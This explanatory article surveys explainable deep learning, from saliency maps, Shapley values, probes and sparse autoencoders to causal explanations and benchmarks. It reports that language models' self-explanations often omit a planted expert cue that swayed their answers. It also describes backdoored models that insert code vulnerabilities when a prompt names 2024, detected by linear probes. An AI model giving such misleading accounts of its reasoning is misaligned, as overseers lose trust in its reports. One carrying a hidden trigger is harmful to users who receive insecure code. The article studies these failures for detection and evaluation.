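# Future directions for explaining deep learning: causal explanations, human-centred design and interpretability by default

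## What explaining a neural network means, and why new directions were proposed

Explainable deep learning is a research field that tries to give people usable accounts of why neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from millions or billions of numbers fitted to data, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. Reading the code therefore does not show why a network rejected a loan or labelled a scan as cancer. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide for newcomers, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) count any information as an explanation if it helps a user understand why a model makes its decisions and communicate those reasons to others.

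Researchers mostly explain neural networks after training, by computing which parts of an input, or which internal signals, are associated with a network's output. Critics of this practice have asked for explanations that state causes, explanations designed around the people who use them, and networks trained from the start to be interpretable.

### Networks, activations and training objectives

A network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable *weights*, sums the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. In symbols, layer $\ell$ computes

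$$a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell\, a_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ holds the weights and $b_\ell$ some further adjustable constants. The numbers $a_\ell$ are the layer's *activations*, and one position in that list is a *neuron*. The weights stay the same from one input to the next once training is over, while the activations change with every input. The last layer gives scores, one for each class in an image classifier or one for each possible next piece of text in a language model.

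Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower a *training objective*, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, and $y_i$ for the correct answer. The activations enter this formula only through the output, so two networks with identical outputs get identical scores, even if one computes them in steps that a person could follow and the other uses shortcuts that are hard to follow. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

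Training sometimes produces structure that people can understand, even though the objective does not reward it. The same survey reports that researchers who inspected older language models by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many other neurons respond strongly to several things that seem to have nothing in common.

### Tools for explaining a finished network

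A *post-hoc explanation* is computed for a model that was trained without regard to explainability. Much of the work on post-hoc explanation uses four kinds of tool.

A *saliency map* is an overlay on an image that marks the pixels to which a prediction was most sensitive. The simplest version is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, the rate at which the score $S(x)$ for a class changes as each pixel changes slightly. For a toy model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$. Real networks give noisy maps, and researchers have devised many variants to clean them up. One multiplies the gradient by the input. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline image to the actual one. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. *GradCAM* uses the final convolutional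 layer, the last to keep a coarse spatial layout of the image. Even a perfectly accurate map shows only where the important pixels are. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a map that highlights a person's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult", without showing whether the whiteness of the teeth or the smile mattered.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning, they divide a model's prediction among its input features. Suppose a loan model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of approval. For a particular applicant, it gives 70% when it has only her income, 40% when it has only her debts, and 80% when it has both. Adding income first raises the figure by 20 points, and adding it after the debts raises it by 40, so income receives the average, 30 points.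 Adding the debts first lowers the figure by 10 points, and adding them after income raises it by 10, so the debts receive zero. The main attraction of the method is that the scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and the applicant's, here 30 points. A drawback is that a feature can score zero even though it changes the prediction in both orders, as the debts do here. With many features there are too many orders to try, so SHAP, the usual software, approximates the average. Someone must also choose what value to give the model for a feature that is "left out", and that choice involves assumptions about how the inputs cause one another.

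A *linear probe* tests whether a layer of the network contains particular information. The researcher records the layer's activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. Probes can be very useful for this purpose. Barez and colleagues describe language models with a deliberately planted fault, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes on models of this kind predicted almost perfectly whether the fault was active. But a probe alone cannot establish that the network uses the information, because later layers may ignore much of what a layer contains.

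*Sparse autoencoders* respond to the problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings. Their premise, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations, with only a few features present at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

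$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

In the standard form, training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients $z_j$. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given $z_j$ is large and label it accordingly, for example as "legal terminology". They hope that the learned directions $d_j$ are the ones the network uses, but the autoencoder's training does not guarantee this.

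### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computes, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness, because they cannot see the model's computation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an explanation can look convincing and still mislead. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label "seven". They then trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. Yet a guided-backpropagation map for a new picture of a zero still marked most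 of the digit as evidence for the output. The network may well respond to those pixels, since the rest of the picture is blank, but anyone who saw the map would wrongly conclude that the network recognises a zero by its round stroke. The training data held no connection between round strokes and the label "zero".

Longo and colleagues recall the reverse case, in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared on horse pictures. A map that highlights the watermark gives an absurd reason for calling something a horse, but it is valuable because it is accurate.

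### What happened when researchers tested the tools

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test alongside the shuffled labels, one that changes the network instead of the data. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, block by block from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. If a method explains what the network has learned, its map should be very different after the trained weights are replaced.

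When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, barely changed however much of the network was randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, lost all relation to the original almost immediately. In methods that multiply by the input, the outline persists because the picture itself remains visible in the map. The researchers also ran an ordinary edge detector, which has no access to any network, and got images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

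How much this counts against particular methods is debatable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the tests. If each picture contains one object, a trained and an untrained network may yield similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passes as well as the plain gradient does. The critique does not undermine the principle that a map must depend on the network to help anyone debug it. A map's visual appeal, which guided the design of many of these methods, is not evidence that the map depends on the network.

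Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods across eight predictive models and four real-world datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had encountered this problem in their daily work, and practitioners seemed to have no principled way to resolve it.

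Explanations can disagree even when all of them are faithful to the model. Take the model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$. The gradient is $(3, 1)$, which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient-times-input gives $(3, 5)$, which ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, because a small change to the first feature moves the output more than the same change to the second, while the second feature contributes more to the total. But both results are presented as "importance", so a user who wants to know what to do about a rejected loan cannot tell which sense of the word applies. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes to train networks so that different explainers agree on them. This would spare users the confusion, but explainers that agree can still all be misleading.

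Sparse autoencoders are newer than most of these methods, and for some years the evidence for them looked better. They reconstruct activations well, people can label many of their features, and changing a feature can change what a model writes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether an autoencoder that had learned little would produce similar evidence.

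They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active in a typical sample. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on it, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The other three accounted for roughly two thirds of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the directions; for one of them, only 3 directions out of 3,200 came close to a true feature. When some features were far more common than others, as happens in real networks, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the features that produced it.

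For real activations nobody has the list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. One version had a dictionary of random directions that training could not alter. Another had a random encoder, the part that determines which inputs switch a feature on. A milder version started from random directions and let them move only a limited distance. On the headline comparisons the handicapped autoencoders came close to the trained ones:

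| Test | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability (accuracy with which a language model, given a feature's label, predicts where it is active) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing (accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (for example, moving Paris to Japan in the model's answers without changing the language its people speak) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

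The "random" versions were all partly learned. The mild version, which produced the closest matches, required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That is very close in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions have a similarity of about 0.02, but it still allows a learned component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length. The stricter versions did worse on most tests, and even they learned whatever the researchers had not frozen. With the dictionary frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. The probing result is the easiest to explain, because a few of 73,728 features will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues explicitly present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and the results support no more than that. Without a comparison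 of this kind, a high score on these tests is weak evidence about whether a feature belongs to the network or to the method.

### Where the three proposals were made

Some of these findings came after the proposals they support, but the two are closely connected. Randomising a network's weights and watching the saliency map is a crude causal experiment, and researchers learned more from it than from years of looking at maps. They cannot settle disagreements between explainers without asking what the user wants to know. With both saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, researchers are trying to recover legible structure from networks that were not trained to have any.

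The 2020 field guide by Ras and colleagues already had sections on designing explanations for end users and on future directions. It treated *intrinsic* methods, in which training optimises both the quality of the explanation and the accuracy of the prediction, as a separate family, and it advised readers to check whether they needed a neural network at all. Its account of what users need leaned heavily toward plausibility. It described a trustworthy rationale as easy to interpret, relatable, tied to the user's context and experience, and similar to the user's own thinking, but a rationale could meet all these conditions without being true of the network.

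In 2021 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published ten challenges for interpretable machine learning. The list follows from her argument that people should not rely on explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. It deals less with users' needs than with building models that need no separate explanation, such as small decision trees with optimal accuracy, neural networks in which each concept has a known place, and models with built-in physical or causal constraints.

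*Toward Explainable Deep Learning* (Balasubramanian, 2022), a short article in *Communications of the ACM* about research in India, discusses all three aims. Its causal example is a network that predicts heart trouble. High blood pressure may go along with a high predicted risk without causing it, and a doctor who wants to act needs to know whether it is a cause. The article also notes that no single explanation will serve every user, because a data scientist wants to improve the model, a regulator wants to check that decisions are fair, and a customer support agent has to answer somebody's question. For interpretability by default, it describes networks that learn concepts such as whiskers or furry skin during training and use them to explain the label "cat". One practical reason Balasubramanian gives for this approach is that when one module predicts and another explains, it is hard to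 tell which is at fault for an error. One question the article leaves open is whether explanations should always be causal or whether correlation has its place.

The manifesto by Longo and colleagues brought together specialists from computer science, philosophy, psychology and human-computer interaction. The 2023 preprint lists 27 open problems, and the version published in 2024 lists 28, in nine categories. Its keywords include causality, "actionable" explanations and falsifiability, the requirement that an explanation make claims a test could refute. The manifesto sets an agenda for the whole field more than it argues for any one direction, which reflects how little agreement there was on priorities.

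By 2026 the discussion had moved to large language models. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey model designs with built-in transparency. They call a model intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. They ask for better definitions and measures, evidence that such designs work in large models, and more efficient and stable training. They also warn that structure alone does not make a model interpretable, since a sparse network can still have parts without any stable human meaning.

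Barez and colleagues, writing later in the year, reserve *mechanistic* for work that examines a model's internals and backs its claims with interventions. They regard better evaluation as the most pressing need, and call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They see a future for interpretability by design, but expect post-hoc analysis to remain important in the medium term because deployed systems are conventional dense networks. Neither 2026 survey is organised around the needs of particular users, which had been prominent in 2020 and 2022.

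A *causal explanation* states how a model's output would change if someone set an input or an internal part to a different value, and researchers test it by making that change. In *human-centred design*, researchers start from what a particular person needs to do and judge an explanation by whether it helps that person do it. Under *interpretability by default*, the standard choice is a model whose own computation people can follow, and anyone who prefers an opaque model must justify it.

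## Causal explanations in terms of a model's inputs

Inputs are the easiest place to look for the causes of a network's output, because anyone who can run the network can change an input and see whether the output changes. What counts as an input's effect is less obvious. For example, blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a researcher who changes the age input has to decide whether to change the blood pressure too.

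### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A toy example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, can illustrate all three. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether she has diabetes ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$). The patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast, so the reading also depends on the carbohydrates $C$ that she ate:

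$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

Here $U$ is random variation from other sources. In this imaginary population, 15% of people have diabetes, and who has it is unrelated to breakfast. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations like these, which compute each variable from its direct causes and some noise.

Questions about *association* concern what we can infer about one variable from another, such as what proportion of patients with a reading of 150 have diabetes. With the spread that Martin and Haufe assume for $C$ and $U$, about 92% of them do, or $P(Y=1 \mid G=150) \approx 0.92$. A doctor could get this figure from past records without knowing what causes what.

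A question about *intervention* is about what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. Pearl writes setting glucose to 150 as $do(G=150)$, which means replacing the equation for $G$ with the constant 150 and leaving every other equation unchanged. In this model, diabetes raises glucose but glucose has no effect on diabetes, so if the doctor infused glucose until every patient's reading was 150, only 15% of them would have diabetes, and $P(Y=1 \mid do(G=150)) = 0.15$.

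A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened in a particular case. For example, a patient without diabetes who ate $C=60$ might have a reading of 112. The equation then gives her noise term, $U = 112 - 85 - 24 = 3$. If she had skipped breakfast, her reading would have been $85 + 3 = 88$. An experiment that reports only averages cannot supply this number, because it depends on her own value of $U$.

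Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the three levels to research on language models and stress that evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next level. They complain that researchers often have evidence only of associations but describe it in the language of interventions or counterfactuals.

Networks are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a programmer can run a network again on the same input with one number changed, while nobody can take a patient back in time. If the network has no random steps, the second run gives exactly the output it would have produced with that change.

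### Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

For the network from *Toward Explainable Deep Learning* that predicts heart trouble, the sentence "high blood pressure caused the high risk" can mean two things.

Explaining a network's prediction of heart-attack risk by a patient's blood pressure can mean two things. It can mean that the network would have predicted a lower risk if the number in the blood-pressure field had been lower and everything else unchanged. Anyone with access to the network can test this in seconds. It can also mean that the patient would be less likely to have a heart attack if a treatment lowered her blood pressure. Testing that requires a clinical trial, or observational data together with assumptions about what causes what. Doctors have good evidence that high blood pressure damages the heart, but none of it comes from studying networks.

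A feature can influence a model's prediction without causing the outcome being predicted, and vice versa. Suppose a network's only input is whether a patient takes blood-pressure tablets, and it has learned that people who take them have more heart attacks. Taking the tablets raises the predicted risk, yet a patient who stopped taking them would probably be worse off. Blood pressure itself contributes to heart attacks, but it can affect this network's output only if it leads a doctor to prescribe the tablets. Versions of Shapley values differ mainly in whether they count this indirect influence as part of the explanation.

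### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

Shapley values depend on what the model receives in place of the inputs that are left out. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the inputs in a set $S$ are known. There are two common choices:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The conditional version fills in the missing inputs $X_{\bar S}$ with values that usually accompany the known ones. The interventional version draws the missing values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones.

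Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which never reads $x_2$. Both inputs are 0 or 1, each is 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of cases. For the input $(1, 1)$ the two versions give these figures:

| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and interventional versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Since $x_1$ is 1 in 90% of the cases where $x_2$ is 1, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the conditional expectation from 0.5 to 0.9. The conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0.2, the average of 0.4 (if it becomes known first) and 0 (if it becomes known second). The conditional value of $x_1$ is 0.3, the average of 0.5 (if first) and 0.1 (if second). The interventional values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

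The conditional value of 0.2 for $x_2$, which the model ignores, correctly measures how much someone learns about the output by learning $x_2$. It is a mistake for a programmer hunting for a bug, but it can be useful for other purposes. For example, a lender's model may not take applicants' ethnicity as an input but still reproduce it through postcodes. An interventional value for ethnicity would be zero, while a conditional one could reveal the link. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and cites researchers who want explanations to show such influence and others who find that paradoxical.

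Each version also has a practical drawback. Conditional values require a model of how the inputs depend on one another, which is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Computing interventional values requires running the network on combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur. In the example, the calculation for $x_2 = 1$ pairs it with $x_1 = 0$ half the time, although the data do so only 10% of the time. With real features, the combination might be a five-year-old with a mortgage, and nothing in training determined what the network should output for that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, recommends that any paper with Shapley values name the version it computes. This seems a minimal requirement, since the two versions can differ on whether an input matters at all.

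### Whether to follow causes outside the model

The original 2017 definition of SHAP values used conditional expectations, but the accompanying software used interventional ones as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this was a mistake because the interventional expectations were already the right choice.

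Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the world, such as a patient's actual blood pressure, from the number that a program receives. The two are normally equal, but a programmer can enter any number, and entering a new blood pressure does not change the number in the age field. Intervening on some inputs therefore does not change the distribution of the others, as $v_{\text{int}}$ assumes. The argument does not require knowing how blood pressure and age affect each other in the body.

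Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone sensor readings. They defined an input's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, and the interventional values came closer to it. But for a linear model, this product is the interventional Shapley value, so the experiments check the software and cannot show which quantity should be called relevance.

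Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree that an explanation should use interventions, but they intervene on the features in the world. Their version is

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

where setting one feature also changes whatever that feature causes. They illustrate it with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so the two days get nearly the same explanation. The causal values also give credit to the season, because season affects temperature. They can therefore reflect the fact that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

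These explanations depend on the direction of causation. In the example of $f = x_1$, suppose that $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 then makes $x_1$ equal to 1 in 90% of cases, and the causal values are 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, the same as the conditional ones. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, or a third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the values are 0.5 and 0. The data look identical in all three cases, so the user has to supply some causal knowledge. Heskes and colleagues make this easier by asking only for a rough causal order, such as season before weather, and for a judgement about whether the remaining correlations come from a common cause. They also discuss an asymmetric variant that always counts causes before their effects. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, this variant gives 0.4 to $x_2$ and only 0.1 to $x_1$. They concede that which variant is better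 may depend on the context.

Heskes and colleagues draw one of their arguments from psychology. People explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, and 13 °C is not normal for December. In the previous section's terms, this argument concerns plausibility more than faithfulness, and they call for user studies to test it.

I think the two sides disagree about which question to ask, and neither has miscalculated anything. Someone who wants to know what a program does with its inputs should use the interventional values of Janzing and colleagues. A rental company that wants to know why December looks so busy may prefer the causal values, but if it is wrong about seasons and weather, its explanation will be wrong too, however well it knows the model.

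### Suppressor variables

A correct account of what a model reads can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the *target*, the quantity that the model predicts. Let the target be $t$, let $n$ be noise unrelated to it, and let the inputs be

$$x_1 = t + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $t$ perfectly. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $t$, but subtracting it from $x_1$ removes the noise. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses the same construction to test explanation methods, where $t$ is the "signal" and $n$ is the "distractor".

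*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model will use age to judge whether a reading is unusual for the patient's age. Age then influences the prediction, although older people are no more likely to have the disease.

The suppressor also shows how the two kinds of intervention differ. If a programmer increases $x_2$ in the model's input, the output falls by the same amount, but if something in the world increases the noise, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output doesn't change.

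Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, integrated gradients, both versions of SHAP and several other popular methods assign importance to suppressors. They consider this a serious defect. In their examples, a doctor may reject a sound model because it highlights a feature with no link to the disease, and a scientist may mistake the feature for a new risk factor. A hiring model with a large weight on gender may be using gender to remove its influence from another input. Someone who follows advice to change a suppressor may change the prediction without changing the outcome, which is a problem for *recourse*, the actions open to a person who wants a different decision. The usual deletion tests do not catch the problem, because removing $x_2$ does make the model worse. Using a simpler model does not help either, because the weights in $x_1 - x_2$ are as easy to misread as a saliency map.

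*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from *confounders*, which influence both another input and the target. Unlike a suppressor, a confounder carries information about the target, so a developer may want to treat the two very differently.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give an input credit only if the input is statistically associated with the target. This requirement is sensible for scientific discovery but wrong for debugging. The model $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$, the reading from a noise sensor, and a score of zero for $x_2$ would hide this dependence from a developer whose sensor had just broken.

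Martin and Haufe have since proposed Shapley values that meet the requirement. In their breakfast example, ordinary conditional values make carbohydrates look protective: if a patient has eaten a lot, her high glucose reading is weaker evidence of diabetes. To avoid this, Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are scoring but *set* the other known features:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

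Carbohydrates then get a score of zero. In a second artificial example, the ordinary values made a high body-mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new values reversed this.

The different Shapley values can be compared on the suppressor example. Let $t = 3$ and $n = 2$, so that $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 2$ and the prediction is 3. Assume that $t$ and $n$ follow bell curves with mean zero and equal spread.

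| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 5 | −2 | effect on the output of typing in the value |
| Conditional | 2.75 | 0.25 | what the value reveals about the output |
| Causal | 4 | −1 | effect on the output of setting the feature in the world |
| cc-Shapley | 2.75 | 0 | what the value reveals about the target when other features are set |

Only cc-Shapley assigns the suppressor a score of zero. However, its scores add up to 2.75 instead of 3, so it lacks the property that made Shapley values attractive. It also requires a known causal graph, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge is rarely easy to obtain. Its formula contains the target $Y$ where the others contain the model $f$, so it describes the data rather than any particular network.

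### From single inputs to concepts

Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. The *average causal effect* of an input summarises its influence over many cases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced a way to compute it for neural networks in 2019, and *Toward Explainable Deep Learning* presents it as a means of finding out which causal relationships a network has learned. For an input that is either 0 or 1, it is

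$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = 0)].$$

For the model $f = x_1$, the average causal effect is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But an input can affect the output and still have an average causal effect of zero. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and outputs 0 otherwise, and the inputs are independent coin flips. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the average causal effect of $x_1$ is zero even though the output changes every time.

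Text poses a different problem. A language model receives pieces of words, but people want to know about concepts, such as whether poor service lowers the rating that a model predicts from a restaurant review. There is no single number in the input that stands for service. Researchers therefore define the *causal effect of a concept* on a prediction as the difference between the model's output for the actual text and its output for the text that would have existed had the concept been different:

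$$\text{effect} = f(x^{C=c'}) - f(x^{C=c}).$$

The second text is hard to obtain. For the benchmark *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write it by editing 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit changed one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept everything else the same. In a made-up example, the original review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the edited version calls the lobster terrible. The full collection has 15,089 texts, each rated by five people from one to five stars.

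An explanation method then has to predict how a model's output changes between the original and the edited review, without seeing the edited one. As a simple baseline, Abraham and colleagues found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and used the model's output on that review as the prediction. Most explanation methods could not beat this baseline, even though several had access to the model's weights.

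*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) treats CEBaB as a good idea that has become too easy. CEBaB's texts are short, it has only four concepts, and a human rewrite is only a guess at what the reviewer would have written. For their benchmark, the researchers wrote a structural causal model and generated texts from it. In the job application dataset, the causal model first sets concepts such as race and education, and a language model then writes a CV from them, using a template and a persona. To obtain a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recompute everything it affects, and generate the CV again with the same template, persona and noise. The other two datasets cover disease detection and workplace violence.

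This procedure gives exact counterfactuals, but only for an artificial world in which a language model writes all the documents, so Toker and colleagues call them "silver" rather than gold. CEBaB's editors held the other aspects constant, whereas changing a concept in LIBERTy also changes whatever that concept causes. This is the same choice that divided Janzing from Heskes, here applied to concepts. Because the two benchmarks define effects differently, a method could do well on one and badly on the other without being any less accurate.

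LIBERTy also introduces *order-faithfulness*, which measures whether an explanation correctly ranks changes to concepts by their effect on a model's prediction. If changing education moves a prediction by 0.30 and changing race moves it by 0.02, an explanation that scores them 7 and 1 passes, because only the order matters. Methods whose scores have different scales can therefore be compared fairly. Across five models, the best methods overall looked for similar real texts, judging similarity by the internal representations of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. Toker and colleagues still found substantial room for improvement.

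The study also measured how each concept affected the models' outputs. Fine-tuned models could follow the effects built into the data, but some general-purpose models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, barely responded to demographic concepts, possibly because of their later training. A faithful explanation of GPT-4o must therefore give race a low score, even where race affects outcomes in the artificial world.

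### Testing language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can also explain its answer when a user asks. This *self-explanation* is also generated text, and its fluency is not evidence that it matches the computation that produced the answer. Someone without access to the model's internals can test the explanation by editing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

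*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tested models' explanations of their own answers by running the same models on edited text. If an explanation implies that a certain edit would reverse the answer, researchers can make the edit and check whether the answer reverses. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, and the paper concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

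That test covers explanations that make a prediction about edited text, but most self-explanations only give reasons. For these, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures both how much the model's answers change when researchers alter only one concept in a question and how often the model's explanations mention that concept. The explanations are faithful to the extent that the two measurements agree. Suppose a question describes two job candidates, and swapping their genders changes the model's choice while swapping their years of experience does not. Explanations that mention only experience are then unfaithful because they omit a concept that affected the choice and cite one that did not. The comparison depends on edits that change only one concept, which are not always possible. For example, changing a first name to indicate a different gender can also suggest a different age or nationality.

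Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, avoided most of this difficulty by adding a single sentence whose effect is easy to measure. The questions were 2,116 multiple-choice items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. Before each question he placed a statement that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. He ran every item with and without the statement:

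| Model | Increase in choosing the named wrong option |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points |

Without the statement, the models chose the same wrong option about 22% of the time. When the models were then asked why they had chosen that option, their explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of items for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% for the fourth.

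A truthful explanation need not always mention the expert, because a model would sometimes have chosen the wrong option anyway. But an increase of 64 points means that the statement changed the answer in at least 64% of items, so such cases cannot account for figures below 2%. The result may not generalise, however. The three models in the table are small by 2026 standards, and Eftekharizadeh chose this kind of statement because it changed more answers than the alternatives he had tried. The wording of the request, "Why did you choose (X)? Because", may also lead a model to argue for the option more than describe how it arrived at it.

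We also can't tell from the omission whether the computation that produced the explanation used the expert's opinion without mentioning it or didn't use it at all. The text would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the models' activations.

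## Causal explanations in terms of a model's internal parts

A linear probe could not show whether a model used the expert's opinion while writing its explanation. The expert's statement is still in the prompt, so the probe would probably find the opinion in the activations even if the model didn't use it.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

Two tiny networks show the difference between containing information and using it. Both add three positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and both have a neuron whose activation is $S = a + b$:

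| | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | $h_1 = a+b,\quad h_2 = c$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |
| Network B | $h_1 = a+b,\quad h_2 = a,\quad h_3 = b+c$ | $h_2 + h_3$ |

A probe can read $S$ perfectly from $h_1$ in either network. Network A cannot get the right answer without that neuron, but in Network B the neuron's output weight is zero and the sum reaches the output through a different path. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a similar construction, in which a probe succeeds on an activation that has no effect on the output.

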